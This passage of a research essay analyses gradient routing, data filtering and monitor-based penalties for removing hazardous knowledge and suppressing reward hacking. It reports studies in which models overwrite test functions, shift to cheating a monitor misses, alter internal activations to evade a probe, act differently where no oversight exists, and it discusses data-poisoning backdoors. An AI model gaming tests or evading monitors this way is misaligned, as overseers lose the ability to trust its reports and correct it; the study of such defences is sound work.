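### Precision in a balanced corpus

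High precision is also easy to achieve in such an evenly split corpus. The table shows what a gate with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate would flag in a million stories from that corpus, and in a million documents of which only 1% are target data.

| | Half are target data | 1% are target data |
|---|---|---|
| Target examples flagged | 400,000 | 8,000 |
| Ordinary examples flagged | 50,000 | 99,000 |
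| Precision | 89% | 7% |

The removable parameters would train on eight target stories for every ordinary one in the balanced corpus, but on about twelve ordinary documents for every target one in the other corpus. No setting on the grid with a useful classifier reproduces the second mixture, because any classifier that does better than chance on a balanced corpus has a precision above 50%. The keyword list for hazardous biology probably had a precision of only about 11% on web pages.

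The grid varies the false positive rate, which determines how much ordinary text the kept parameters lose. Precision is the share of the removable parameters' training text that is target text. If most of that text is ordinary, these parameters may never specialise enough to absorb the target examples that the gate misses. The grid can't test this, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim that a routing gate needs high precision.

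A little evidence comes from an accident in a project by Roland and colleagues, in which general-text gradients leaked into the specialist modules. The modules became worse at their subjects, but removal hardly changed. The ablated model's score on the removed subjects was 0.70 with the leak and 0.69 without it, where lower is better. So removal can still work well when the modules are diluted. But every label in that test was correct, so the kept parameters had no missed target data to learn from and removal did not depend on absorption.

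The grid's false positives were also English stories chosen at random, which have little in common with Spanish. An ordinary document that a biology classifier wrongly flags, however, is probably about biology or medicine. Routing many such documents could remove a whole neighbouring subject from the deployed model, even if the overall false positive rate were low.

### GRAM and missing labels

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues introduced gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), the method behind the separate subject modules described earlier. Each block of the model keeps its usual MLP and gains a small one for each subject. The block adds the outputs of whichever modules are on, so a developer can remove a subject by turning its module off.

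They measured the results with the compute ratio. Equal drops in loss become more expensive as a model improves, so a loss difference of 0.1 can represent very different amounts of training. Roland and colleagues therefore fitted a curve L(s) to an ordinary model's loss on each subject after s training steps, and used it to convert losses back into steps:

compute ratio = L⁻¹(tested model's loss) ÷ L⁻¹(ordinary model's final loss)

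A model learns some of what it needs for specialist text from general text, so a ratio of 0.60 doesn't mean that it learned 60% of the target data. On children's stories, models trained on perfectly filtered data still had an average ratio of 0.78 on topics they had never seen.

Subtracting the ratio from 1 gives something close to the compute penalty in the Wikipedia experiment, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Shilov and colleagues fitted their curve to finished models of four sizes, while Roland and colleagues followed one model through training.

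In the half-labelled test described earlier, GRAM reached 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering reached 0.85. These averages over three runs were precise to about 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, with a ratio of 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

The result covers only missing labels, at one rate. Every label that remained was correct, so the gate in effect had 50% recall and perfect precision. Roland and colleagues also got good results with missing labels only after shrinking each module from about 10% of the ordinary MLP's size to 1.25%. A developer rarely knows how many target documents the gate has missed, so choosing the right module size before training may be hard. The larger GRAM models, with up to 5 billion parameters, all trained with complete labels.

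### When the labels are complete

Gradient routing's advantage over filtering depends on missing labels. In a reply to *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, one commenter argued that the safety gap between the two methods probably closes as labelling approaches 100%. The choice would then depend on ordinary performance, where filtering is probably better.

Most of the evidence supports this. Filtering resisted retraining best in the 2024 experiment when every label was present, and SGTM's advantage in removal disappeared at perfect recall. Roland and colleagues call filtering the gold standard when labels are complete. In their experiment on children's stories, GRAM's average ratio was 0.77 on removed topics and 0.94 on ordinary ones, compared with 0.78 and 0.96 for filtering. These differences are within the experiment's margin of error, so GRAM roughly matched filtering.

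GRAM can still save money when a developer needs several versions of a model. In the main dual-use experiment, producing five versions took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. A developer who needs only one model without the dangerous subjects doesn't get this saving. GRAM also makes training more complicated. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and is not sure it will ever use the method in a production model.

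Labels for a web-scale corpus are never complete. In the bilingual experiment, routing removed clearly more than filtering did even when the labels missed only 1% of the Spanish. But a developer could also spend routing's extra compute on a better classifier. SGTM's overhead on general subjects in the Wikipedia experiment was about 5% of training compute, whereas the most compute-intensive filter for hazardous biology used less than 1%. None of these experiments gave the filter's classifier the same extra compute. Doing so could reduce routing's advantage considerably.

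### Does absorption explain the results?

Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but say they have not directly investigated this explanation. Cloud and colleagues, who proposed absorption, call the learning dynamics of gradient routing an open question. Ward and colleagues' evidence for absorption in reinforcement learning is weak.

Alternatively, the kept parameters may learn from missed target data but depend on the removable parameters to use what they have learned. Ablation would then raise the loss on target text without removing all the knowledge. SGTM's training on confident ordinary data prevents this dependence for ordinary text, but it doesn't train the kept parameters to process target text on their own.

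Relearning tests can help separate the two explanations because a model should recover hidden knowledge faster than it learns missing knowledge. SGTM's fast early recovery on Wikipedia suggests some dependence, but its slow recovery overall suggests that most of the biology knowledge was missing. Routing also kept its lead in the 2024 experiment after retraining on 64 target stories. Dependence therefore seems to explain at most part of the effect, although nobody has run relearning tests on the bilingual models that produced the leakage figures.

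SGTM's Wikipedia model was bad at biology even before ablation, which raises a further doubt. The essay argues that training does not push a model to store dangerous facts twice if it can get them from the removable parameters, provided these are large enough to hold them. In this model they apparently were not. The model must therefore have made large errors on the biology that the classifier missed, and those errors should have caused the kept parameters to learn a lot of it. SGTM nevertheless removed more biology than either filter. Either a modest reduction in the errors is enough to limit what the kept parameters learn, or absorption is only part of the reason.

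The explanation affects how a developer should set the gate. If it is mainly absorption, the gate has to flag enough target data early enough for the removable parameters to specialise, and too many false positives could prevent that. If it is mainly dependence, a low leakage figure may overstate the protection, especially for a model with published weights, which anyone can train further.

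## What happens when the errors are systematic and the model learns by reinforcement?

When a model learns by reinforcement, it produces its own training data, so a mistake the monitor makes consistently can become more common with every training step. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts each problem several times. Training makes the attempts that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. A cheating attempt the monitor misses usually scores well, so the next batch contains more attempts like it.

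Suppose a model cheats in two ways. Kind A makes up 90% of its cheats and the monitor always catches it, while kind B makes up the other 10% and is never caught, so the monitor's recall is 90%. If the developer penalises flagged attempts, A stops earning reward while B still earns full reward. If each training step raises the odds of B by 5%, B grows from 1% of all attempts to half of them in about 94 steps. By then A has probably vanished, and the same monitor's recall is close to zero. A monitor that caught a random 90% of both kinds would keep its 90% recall, because both kinds would earn the same average reward.

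### Penalise, screen or route

A developer can lower the reward of a flagged attempt (a penalty), drop the attempt from the update (screening), or route its update to removable parameters. A penalty isn't strictly an update gate, because the penalised attempt still trains every parameter, teaching the model to avoid what it did in that attempt.

A little algebra shows when a penalty deters cheating. Suppose passing the tests earns C, the penalty is P, cheating always passes, and an honest attempt passes with probability s. The monitor flags a share r of cheats and a share f of honest attempts. The average rewards are:

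cheating: C − r · P

honest work: s · C − f · P

Honest work pays better when:

(r − f) · P > (1 − s) · C

If the penalty equals the reward for passing and the model can solve 20% of the problems, recall has to exceed the false positive rate by more than 80 percentage points. A larger penalty reduces the required gap. Each extra point of false positives cancels a point of recall, so the two errors matter equally under a penalty. But if the monitor never detects some kind of cheating, recall for that kind is 0, and no penalty is large enough to deter it.

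Under screening, false positives can make misses worse. If a batch of 256 attempts contains 20 cheats and the monitor catches 15, five cheats remain. Those five make up about 2% of the remaining attempts if the monitor also flags 5% of the honest ones, but about 17% if it flags 90%, which gives them much more influence on the update.

Routing doesn't change the reward, so while the removable parameters are on, detected cheating gets as much reward as undetected cheating. The model therefore gains nothing by switching to a kind of cheating that the monitor can't detect.

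| Use of the flag | A caught cheat | A false positive | A kind of cheat that is always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Becomes less likely | Discourages honest work that resembles cheating | Keeps its full reward and replaces the kinds that are caught |
| Screening | Has no effect | Wastes an honest attempt and gives missed cheats more weight | Trains the whole model, while rival kinds get no credit |
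| Routing | Trains only the removable parameters | Puts honest skill where ablation deletes it | Trains both groups, and the damage depends on how much the removable parameters absorb |

### Random errors in a coding benchmark

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared several remedies for cheating in environments with deliberate loopholes. In their coding benchmark, from December 2025, Qwen3-4B was trained on 992 medium and hard LeetCode programming problems and could pass by overwriting the function that tested its code. Before training, it overwrote the function or tried to in 0.09% of its attempts. After 200 training steps without a monitor, it cheated on about 79% of test problems.

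The researchers knew which attempts were cheats, so they could use the true labels as a perfect monitor or flip some at random to imitate a worse one. They also tried two realistic monitors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal values) and a language model acting as a judge. They ran each setting three times.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
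| True labels | 100% | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| True labels with random errors | 90% | One run of three cheated | Less effective than the penalty |
| True labels with random errors | 70% | No run cheated more than 20% of the time | Less effective than the penalty |
| Probe | About 80% | No run cheated | One run of three cheated |
| Judge | About 50% | No run cheated more than 20% of the time | Two runs of three cheated |

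Penalties stopped cheating better than screening did, but at the same accuracy, the models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems. GRPO gives one score to a whole answer, so wrongly penalising an answer discourages all the good code in it. The judge caught 85% to 95% of cheats, but its accuracy was low because it also flagged many honest attempts. In two of the failed screening runs, the monitor was removing most of the batch when cheating took over, much as in the example of the 256 attempts.

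Three runs are too few for fine comparisons, so it was probably chance that the 90% monitor did worse than the 70% one under a penalty. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeats the comparison with ten runs per setting and twice as many training steps. The realistic monitors did much worse this time, and most runs ended in cheating whether the penalty came from a probe or a judge. This may be partly because the new probe learned from other datasets, whereas the earlier probe had learned from examples of the same loophole.

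Monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as realistic monitors of similar or higher accuracy, both at suppressing cheating and at preserving coding skill. Random errors have no pattern to exploit, so the model can only choose whether to cheat. In this benchmark, passing earns 3 points, code that runs earns another 0.5, and the penalty is 3. Under the 90% monitor, cheating earns 0.8 on average. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25, given that the model solves roughly 35% of problems and the monitor wrongly penalises some honest work.

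By the same calculation, cheating should earn 1.4 points under the 70% monitor, compared with 0.65 for honest work. Yet in the earlier benchmark, the cheating rate stayed at or below 20% in every run with penalties from that monitor, and even the judge, which was about 50% accurate, gave some protection. Average rewards therefore don't fully predict whether a model will learn to cheat.

The algebra also suggests that a penalty should work better on easier problems, because honest attempts pass more often. When Wong and colleagues raised the starting solve rate from 20% to 49%, models cheated in fewer runs, with or without a monitor. Without a monitor, the share of runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%. The reward comparison can't explain this drop, since unmonitored cheating always earns at least as much reward as honest work. Perhaps a model that already earns rewards honestly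 is less likely to find the loophole.

A penalty also pushes the model towards avoiding detection. In the runs with a probe, the models first exploited mistakes that the probe already made. Once cheating was common, their internal values shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores. Screening prevented this shift completely, though models in some runs still cheated by exploiting the probe's original mistakes. With a judge, screening was no better than a penalty.

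A second monitor may make the same errors as the first. In three runs trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same attempts. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may simply have been too weak, but a developer still shouldn't assume that two language models make independent errors.

A monitor that reads something other than the text or the internal values may miss different cases. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compute the gradient each attempt would produce, sort the gradients into two clusters, and label each cluster by inspecting 16 examples. On logic problems this detector had an F1 of around 0.8, compared with about 0.4 for a language-model judge. Selecting training attempts by its scores reduced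 cheating and improved performance on the real task. But its errors also depend on the base rate. The F1 fell once more than 90% of attempts on a mathematics task were cheats, because the clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size.

### GRAFT and its two adapters

Ward and colleagues designed their method for monitors with a blind spot. They call it GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning. The original model stays frozen, and each of its layers gains two small adapters of equal size, one to keep and one to remove. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two together add about 0.7% to the parameter count. Each training step works as follows:

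1. With both adapters on, the model attempts problems from the target environment, where cheating is possible. With the removable adapter off, it also attempts problems from a separate anchor environment.
2. The monitor flags the cheats it recognises in the target environment. Every attempt keeps its reward.
3. Unflagged attempts update both adapters.
4. Flagged attempts update only the removable adapter, with the gradient doubled.
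5. Attempts in the anchor environment update only the kept adapter.

The doubling in step 4 keeps the reward signal neutral. Both adapters normally help make a successful attempt more likely, so masking one roughly halves that increase in likelihood. Without the doubling, the model would learn recognised cheats more slowly than unrecognised ones, and the monitor would in effect be part of the reward.

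GRPO's comparison with the group average needs a correction too. Suppose a group contains one flagged cheat with a reward of 1, one honest success with a reward of 1, and two honest failures with a reward of 0. The average is 0.5, so the success counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5. The kept adapter never trains on the cheat, so the values it trains on add up to −0.5. Ward and colleagues found that this kind of imbalance made the deployed model unstable, so they leave flagged attempts out of the average. The average is then ⅓, the success counts as +⅔ and each failure as −⅓, and the values add up to zero.

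### A blind spot in an 8-billion-parameter model

The main test used Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic puzzles with editable tests described earlier, with ordinary LeetCode problems as the anchor environment. The monitor caught every instance of one kind of cheating and missed every other kind.

Under a penalty, the model stopped using the kind of cheating that the monitor recognised and used another kind in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made no real difference, as the algebra predicts when r is 0. A developer who could see only the kind the monitor recognised might have thought the model wasn't cheating.

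With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After one adapter was ablated, the rate was 1.6%, lower than the 4.7% at the start of training. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model solved roughly 16 to 19 percentage points more than the starting model. A control run that trained both adapters on everything and then removed one still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so routing was responsible for most of the improvement.

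This is a strong result for deployment but a weak test of absorption. The model found the kind of cheating that the monitor recognises, which earned as much reward as any other, and the unrecognised kinds never became common. Ward and colleagues call this preempting exploration. The kept adapter therefore had few missed cheats to learn from. A penalty creates the opposite situation because it discourages the easy, recognised kind and leaves the model to find one that the monitor can't detect.

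In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, or asks it to cheat, and removes that instruction before deployment. This method did as well as GRAFT on both cheating and honest performance when only half of the puzzles allowed cheating. It needs no monitor during training, although Ward and colleagues used one beforehand to choose the prompts.

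### Lower recall

Ward and colleagues tested absorption harder in six small environments, using a model with 135 million parameters. Each environment gave extra reward for a bad habit, such as flattery or needless repetition, and the monitor detected only some forms of it. Models trained with penalties or filtering used the undetected forms almost exclusively. Models trained with GRAFT used both kinds when both adapters were on, and ablation removed most of both.

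Building a separate environment for such a small model was hard, so the anchor updates in these environments came from the same problems, with a penalty on flagged attempts. The monitor's verdicts therefore affected the kept adapter's reward, though only on a fifth of the attempts.

The next test lowered recall further by having the monitor flag each recognisable cheat with a probability of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1. The monitor still missed all the unrecognisable cheats, so its true recall was lower than these probabilities. In one environment, it could recognise only about a fifth of the starting model's cheats, so a setting of 0.1 would have caught about 2% of them. At every setting, GRAFT left less cheating than a penalty did, and it often cut cheating a good deal even at 0.1, but it also often did worse on the honest task.

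A larger experiment tested low recall without reinforcement. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of coding transcripts, half of which contained cheating, and labelled a random 20% of the cheats. They prompted the finished model to cheat on 99 new tasks, and it never did. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of the tasks. A model trained with both adapters but no routing cheated on about 80%.

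Zero out of 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and this was a single training run. Without the prompt to cheat, most methods had rates below 5% and the comparison was unclear. The labels also covered a random sample of cheats, so the removable adapter was trained on examples of every common kind. The experiment supports GRAFT when a monitor misses cheats at random, but a monitor that consistently misses certain kinds would be a harder test.

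### Swapping what the monitor can see

GRAFT's success depended on which forms of cheating the monitor missed. In three of the small environments, Ward and colleagues swapped the forms of cheating that the monitor could and couldn't recognise. GRAFT still removed nearly all the cheating in two of them, but in the third, a set of addition problems, the deployed model cheated about 60% of the time.

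The starting model's behaviour gives a rough estimate of each monitor's recall in that environment. The model cheated in 14.7% of attempts. The original monitor would have missed the cheating in 2.8% of all attempts, for a recall of about 81%. The swapped monitor would have caught at least the cheating that the original missed, for a recall of 19% or somewhat more. Low recall alone may not explain its failure.

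Another of the six environments is evidence against that. Its questions were about household objects, and its monitor used the same rule as the swapped monitor. The starting model cheated in 8% of all attempts there and cheated undetected in 6.4%, so the monitor's recall was 20%. GRAFT worked in this environment, so two gates with the same rule and nearly the same starting recall had opposite results.

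Ward and colleagues attribute the successful swaps to the large share of cheats that remained detectable. That share can change a lot during training. They designed the environments so that an unmonitored model would come to rely heavily on detectable cheating, and in the object environment it used detectable and undetectable forms together. On the addition problems, the swap probably made the most common form undetectable. The removable adapter then had few flagged examples to learn from, while missed cheats kept training both adapters.

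### The price in ordinary performance

Routing lets the full model cheat freely, which can leave few honest attempts to learn from. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model couldn't easily distinguish the problems that rewarded cheating, so it tried to cheat on all of them. The kept adapter therefore got no examples of the honest behaviour it was supposed to learn. Penalties did slightly better there because they reduced the reward for cheating, which pushed the model back towards sorting. GRAFT doesn't change the reward, so it can't correct the model this way.

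Anchor updates can supply some of the missing practice. When Ward and colleagues removed them from the six small environments, performance on the honest task fell to almost nothing in two and below the starting model's in a third. Removing them made no significant difference on the arithmetic puzzles, perhaps because training was short. A developer can also combine methods, such as by using one monitor for penalties and another for routing.

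### What the experiments leave out about false positives

None of these routing experiments varies the monitor's false positives. Ward and colleagues designed their setup so that every flagged attempt was a cheat, and their recall tests only removed correct flags. The case for a high-precision gate in reinforcement learning therefore has not been tested directly.

The closest evidence concerns penalties and screening. Flipping labels at random creates false positives and misses in equal proportion, so it can't separate their effects. Wong and colleagues also varied the probe's threshold to give false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and recall rose with them. Penalties with low recall didn't stop cheating at all, and the researchers recommend high recall even if it means many false positives.

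Their measure of a monitor's strength divides the average size of the penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps. Cheating has not yet emerged in those steps, so the penalties must fall almost entirely on honest attempts. Settings that scored higher on this measure had less cheating later, with a correlation of −0.65, presumably because the settings that penalized honest work more at the start also penalized cheating more once it appeared. To isolate the effect of the false positives, an experiment would have to hold recall fixed.

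Lowering the threshold, combined with easier problems and either a stronger judge or screening, also helped outside coding. In a medical chat environment where models learned to agree with a patient's wrong guess, this combination cut that behaviour by 22 to 23 percentage points compared with no monitor. Performance fell by about one point with a probe and not at all with a judge.

For routing, the low base rate at the start of training could make false positives much more harmful. In the LeetCode benchmark, 0.09% of attempts were cheats or attempted cheats. At that rate, a monitor with perfect recall and a 5% false positive rate would raise about 13 false alarms per batch of 256 attempts and catch about one cheat every four batches, so its precision would be under 2%. Once half of all attempts are cheats, the same monitor would have a precision of about 95%.

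GRAFT would thus begin by sending honest programming to the removable adapter, with doubled gradients. If early specialisation reinforces itself, as it may in pretraining, some of that skill could stay there until ablation deletes it. Delaying routing until cheating becomes common would raise precision, but the first cheats would train the kept adapter too. Starting with a strict threshold and loosening it as the share of cheats grows might work better than either approach. Nobody has tried these schedules on a monitor with known false positives.

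### When the model can tell that nobody is checking

Random errors are harmless only if the model can't predict them. Cloud and colleagues show this with an agent that moves around a five-by-five grid. An episode ends when the agent reaches one of two targets, a diamond or a ghost, and the developer wants it to reach the diamond. Each target square is randomly assigned to be under oversight or not, and the developer learns which target the agent reached only if that target's square is under oversight. But the agent can see which squares are under oversight.

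In the simplest training method, the agent lost a point for reaching a ghost under oversight and gained a point every other time it reached a target. It learned to avoid ghosts when the developer could check and to visit nearby ghosts when the developer couldn't. Labels were missing at random, but the agent could see where, so it could behave as if the monitor had a fixed blind spot.

The routed version had two small expert networks and a third network that blended their outputs. A labelled episode updated only the expert for the target reached, while an unlabelled episode updated all three networks. After training, Cloud and colleagues used only the diamond expert. It did fairly well with 1% oversight, and with 5% it matched the other methods when they had six times as much. Training on labelled episodes alone failed, no matter how long it ran.

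A later replication weakens the case for routing here. The simple method's results improved at first and got worse only as the agent learned to exploit the gaps. The replicators set aside half of the labelled episodes for validation and kept the version of the agent that scored best on them. This early stopping did slightly worse than routing at 1% oversight and about as well at most other levels. The gridworld therefore shows that routing can work with very few labels, but not that it beats an alternative as simple as early stopping.

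Early stopping requires validation episodes that resemble the situations the agent will meet later. If a monitor can't recognise some kind of cheating, validation episodes labelled by that monitor won't reveal when the cheating begins. The developer would need a more reliable source of labels, even if only for a few episodes.

### Why one recall figure is not enough

A monitor's overall recall is an average over the kinds of cheating that the model currently uses:

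recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here rᵢ is the recall on kind i, and wᵢ is that kind's share of all cheats. If the errors are random, every rᵢ is the same, so the average recall stays the same whatever the model does. When errors are systematic, recall differs between kinds, so the average depends on their shares, which training changes.

A penalty moves weight towards the kinds with the lowest recall, because those keep most of their reward. With enough training, overall recall approaches the lowest rᵢ among the kinds the model has discovered. Something like this may have happened when Wong and colleagues trained models to write short biographies and the models learned to pad them with invented facts. The probe's recall was 68% on its own training data but only about 30% on the invention that emerged during reinforcement. Some of that drop may be due to the difference between the two kinds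 of text.

Routing removes this pressure, because the reward is the same for every kind of cheat. The share of each kind can still shift for other reasons, such as one kind being easier to learn. The missed cheats that reach the kept parameters will still mostly be the kinds for which the classifier has low recall.

Two monitors can both have 80% recall on five equally common kinds of cheating but make different errors. One misses a random 20% of each kind, while the other catches every case of four kinds and none of the fifth. Only the first gives the removable parameters flagged examples of every kind. With the second, protection against the fifth kind depends on whether features learned from the other four also help with it. That depends on how similarly the model represents the kinds, which recall doesn't measure.

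## How should a gate be tested before and after training?

A developer can count a gate's mistakes before training, but has to train a model to measure how much they matter. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, filtered collections of captioned images containing planted examples that teach a model a false association. For one type of attack, their filter removed 91% of the planted examples, yet the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 93% without the filter. To test a gate thoroughly, a developer therefore needs to audit its decisions first and then train small models on the data it accepts.

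### Auditing both sides of the threshold

Precision is the easier figure to measure. Reviewers read a random sample of flagged documents and count how many are target data. For setting A in the invented corpus, reviewing 400 documents would give an estimate of about 31%, give or take 4.5 percentage points.

Recall takes more work, because the misses are scattered among the documents that the gate left alone. Setting A leaves 971,200 documents unflagged. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no target data. If a share m of the unflagged documents were target data, the chance of drawing none would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 0.1%. That value is the 95% upper bound. For a sample of n documents with no finds, it is roughly:

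upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

In the invented corpus, 0.1% of the unflagged documents is about 970 misses. An audit that finds no misses in 3,000 documents therefore can't rule out a gate that misses almost as many as the 1,000 that setting A misses.

| Unflagged documents read, none of them target data | Upper bound on the share that is target data | Misses this still allows | Lowest recall this allows, with 9,000 hits |
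|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2,900 | 76% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 970 | 90% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 240 | 97% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 97 | 99% |

If missed documents were as potent as the 250 planted ones in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, a developer would need the 12,000-document audit.

A 3,000-document audit of setting A would typically find about three misses. That result is compatible with 200 to 2,800 misses in the whole corpus, which corresponds to a recall between 76% and 98%.

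Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly label one ordinary document in 1,000 as target data, they will report about three misses for a perfect gate in a sample of about 3,000, so a second reviewer should check every document labelled as target data. If reviewers recognise only 80% of target documents, the upper bound on missed documents rises by a quarter. Adding known target documents to the sample measures how many the reviewers overlook.

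On web pages, O'Brien and colleagues audited only the documents that their keyword list had flagged.

### A cheaper audit

Random sampling wastes most of the reviewers' time when target data are rare. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) describes tasks with one positive in a million or more cases, where most existing methods gave poor estimates or cost too much. A cheaper approach uses the classifier's scores to choose which cases to review.

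Suppose 900 of setting A's 1,000 misses are among the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged documents. Reviewers could read 1,500 documents from that group and 1,500 from the other 921,200, estimate the misses in each group, and add the two estimates. The standard error of the total would be about 300 misses, compared with 570 for 3,000 documents drawn at random. Reviewers would have to read nearly 11,000 randomly drawn documents to get the same standard error.

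Importance sampling goes further and gives each document its own chance of selection. Each target document found is then weighted by the inverse of that chance, so one with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. Marchant's method adjusts the chances as labels come in. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) reports that Poisson sampling, which uses a separate random draw to decide whether to include each document, outperforms importance sampling in theory and in experiments. Reviewers can use the same labelled sample to estimate precision, recall and F1.

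The saving leaves confident misses, the target documents to which the classifier gives very low scores, poorly measured. If the two-group audit found no target documents among the 1,500 low-scoring documents it sampled, the low-scoring group could still contain as many as about 1,800 misses, and finding just one would add 614 to the estimate. Confident misses are also the misses most likely to enter a confident ordinary set chosen by score. A developer who builds such a set should audit it separately, with a random sample.

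### Errors by subject, at the real base rate

A gate's overall recall can improve while it still misses almost every example of one kind. Li and colleagues' filter caught 70% of one mixture of examples from four attacks and 86% of a second mixture. In both mixtures, it missed at least 99% of the examples from one attack, and overall recall rose largely because the second mixture contained fewer examples from that attack.

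A developer should therefore measure recall separately for each kind of target data. If a gate flags all of 59 randomly chosen examples of one kind, the developer can be 95% confident that its recall on that kind is at least 95%. Ten kinds would need 590 examples. The developer has to find these without using the gate, for instance by asking specialists, because examples collected with the gate's own keywords won't include the ones those keywords miss. The developer should also measure false positives separately for each ordinary subject, especially the subjects closest to the target.

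The test set should also have the same base rate as the training data, or the developer should reweight the results to match it. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) does this for a classifier that looks for internal waves, which travel below the sea surface, in satellite radar images. The threshold is chosen on one set of images and applied unchanged to a sealed set, so tuning doesn't inflate the final score. The paper prioritizes precision and requires a recall of only at least 80%, because reprocessing the images recovers random misses, though not systematic ones. That reasoning does not apply to an update gate, because a missed document changes the model before anyone can check it again.

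In reinforcement learning, the test examples should come from the model being trained. A gate tested on solutions from elsewhere may only be distinguishing outside text from the model's own, as happened in the steering-vector experiment. The model's behavior also changes during training, so the developer needs to test the gate on attempts saved from several points and audit unflagged attempts again at each one.

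### Data with nothing to catch

Another useful test is to run the gate on data that contain no target examples, where every flag is a false alarm. Li and colleagues did this with TraceGuard. Their filter ranks examples on six features, such as how often a phrase recurs and whether similar images have similar captions. It then identifies examples near the top of several rankings and automatically sets how much to remove. Across 19 attacks, it caught an average of 98.4% of planted examples and removed 5.4% of clean ones.

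On collections with no planted examples, the filter still removed 5% to 10% of the data when all the images came from one source, and 20% when they came from four. In the four-source collection, it removed 41% of the examples from CC3M, a set of captioned web images, but only 6% of those from another source. It removed only 5% of CC3M when that set was filtered on its own.

This is probably partly because the rankings are relative. An example's position depends on what else is in the collection, and some example always ranks first. Even if no group of examples stands out, TraceGuard still starts from the smallest removal fraction on its list. Any gate that flags a fixed share of its input, such as the top 5%, has the same weakness, because it will flag that share even when the corpus is clean.

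Testing on clean data is also worthwhile for a classifier with a fixed score threshold, which may flag nothing, because it measures the false positive rate without reviewers. It is difficult to find data that are certainly clean but close enough to the target to be hard to classify. In reinforcement learning, a developer can use an environment where cheating is impossible, such as the version of the arithmetic puzzles on which Ward and colleagues measured honest performance.

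### Random and irrelevant gates

A gate can look effective because it removes a lot of data. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) deals with this problem in finance, where automated systems test trading strategies and a gate decides which results to accept. The study plants known signals in the data and compares each gate with a coin flip that accepts the same share of candidates. A gate that does no better than the coin flip is merely conservative. The planted signals also exposed a silent failure in which criteria based on absolute returns rejected every candidate, including a strong, real signal.

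Li and colleagues ran the equivalent test on training data. Their filter cut one backdoor attack's success rate from 89% to 4%. Removing the same number of examples at random left it at 89%.

For gradient routing, the equivalent control sends the removable parameters as many examples as the gate flags, but chooses them at random. A second control should use a meaningful but irrelevant classifier, such as one that detects sport. The vampire-werewolf placebo served this purpose in the steering-vector experiment, where a random direction alone would have been too weak a control. A third control trains both sets of parameters on everything and then ablates one, as Ward and colleagues did, to show how much of the effect comes from ablation alone.

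### Training runs with known errors

The first small training runs should show which of the gate's errors cause the damage. Li and colleagues tested this by training models on several versions of the same data. The table gives results for the attack that survived filtering and for a second attack, where filtering worked but the model became worse at its ordinary task. Each result comes from a single new run, so the starting rate for the first attack differs from the 93% above.

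| Examples removed | First attack: success rate | Second attack: ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 90% |
| Everything the filter flagged | 92% | 72% |
| Only the planted examples it caught | 79% | 70% |
| All planted examples | 2% | 70% |
| Random ordinary examples | 94% | 93% |

The first attack succeeded because of the misses, since removing them as well brought the success rate down to 2%. In the second, false alarms can't explain the loss of accuracy, because accuracy fell just as far when the developers kept every ordinary example. A developer who had seen only the second row might have blamed the false alarms and raised the threshold, which would not have improved accuracy.

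The next runs inject errors to find out how a better or worse gate would change the results. They follow Shilov and colleagues' bilingual grid, with three changes. Target data should be rare, because a balanced corpus can't produce the low precision of a real gate. Some runs should put target examples in the confident ordinary set, which Shilov and colleagues kept clean. Some should also concentrate the errors in one subject. With five target subjects and a 20% miss rate, one run would hide a random fifth of the labels in every subject, and another would hide every label in one subject. Comparing the two would show whether the removable parameters absorb a subject that the gate never flags. The same design works for false positives, with all of them placed in one neighbouring subject.

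Four miss rates and four false positive rates make 16 combinations. Testing each with scattered and concentrated errors, and with a clean and a contaminated confident ordinary set, brings the total to 64. Judging by model size and training steps, about 68 runs of Shilov and colleagues' smallest bilingual model would use as much compute as one run of their largest.

Leakage was higher in the smaller models, so a developer should repeat a few combinations at a larger size before relying on results from small runs. A small model may also learn almost nothing about a subject that makes up 1% of its data, in which case there is nothing to remove. A developer can check for this with an ungated run. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that biology's share of their Wikipedia corpus, about 4%, is probably higher than the share of hazardous text in practice.

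### Why the loss after ablation can mislead

After each run, the developer ablates the removable parameters and measures the model on target data, neighbouring subjects and general text. A high loss on target data is not enough to show success, because it can have a shallow cause.

Suppose a bilingual model gives the correct Spanish word a probability of 0.2, all other Spanish words 0.79 and English words 0.01. The loss is 1.6. If ablation lowers the score of every Spanish word by 10 and changes nothing else, the correct word's probability drops to about 0.0009 and the loss rises to 7.0. The model still ranks the Spanish words exactly as before, so it has kept its knowledge of Spanish, but it now almost always predicts English.

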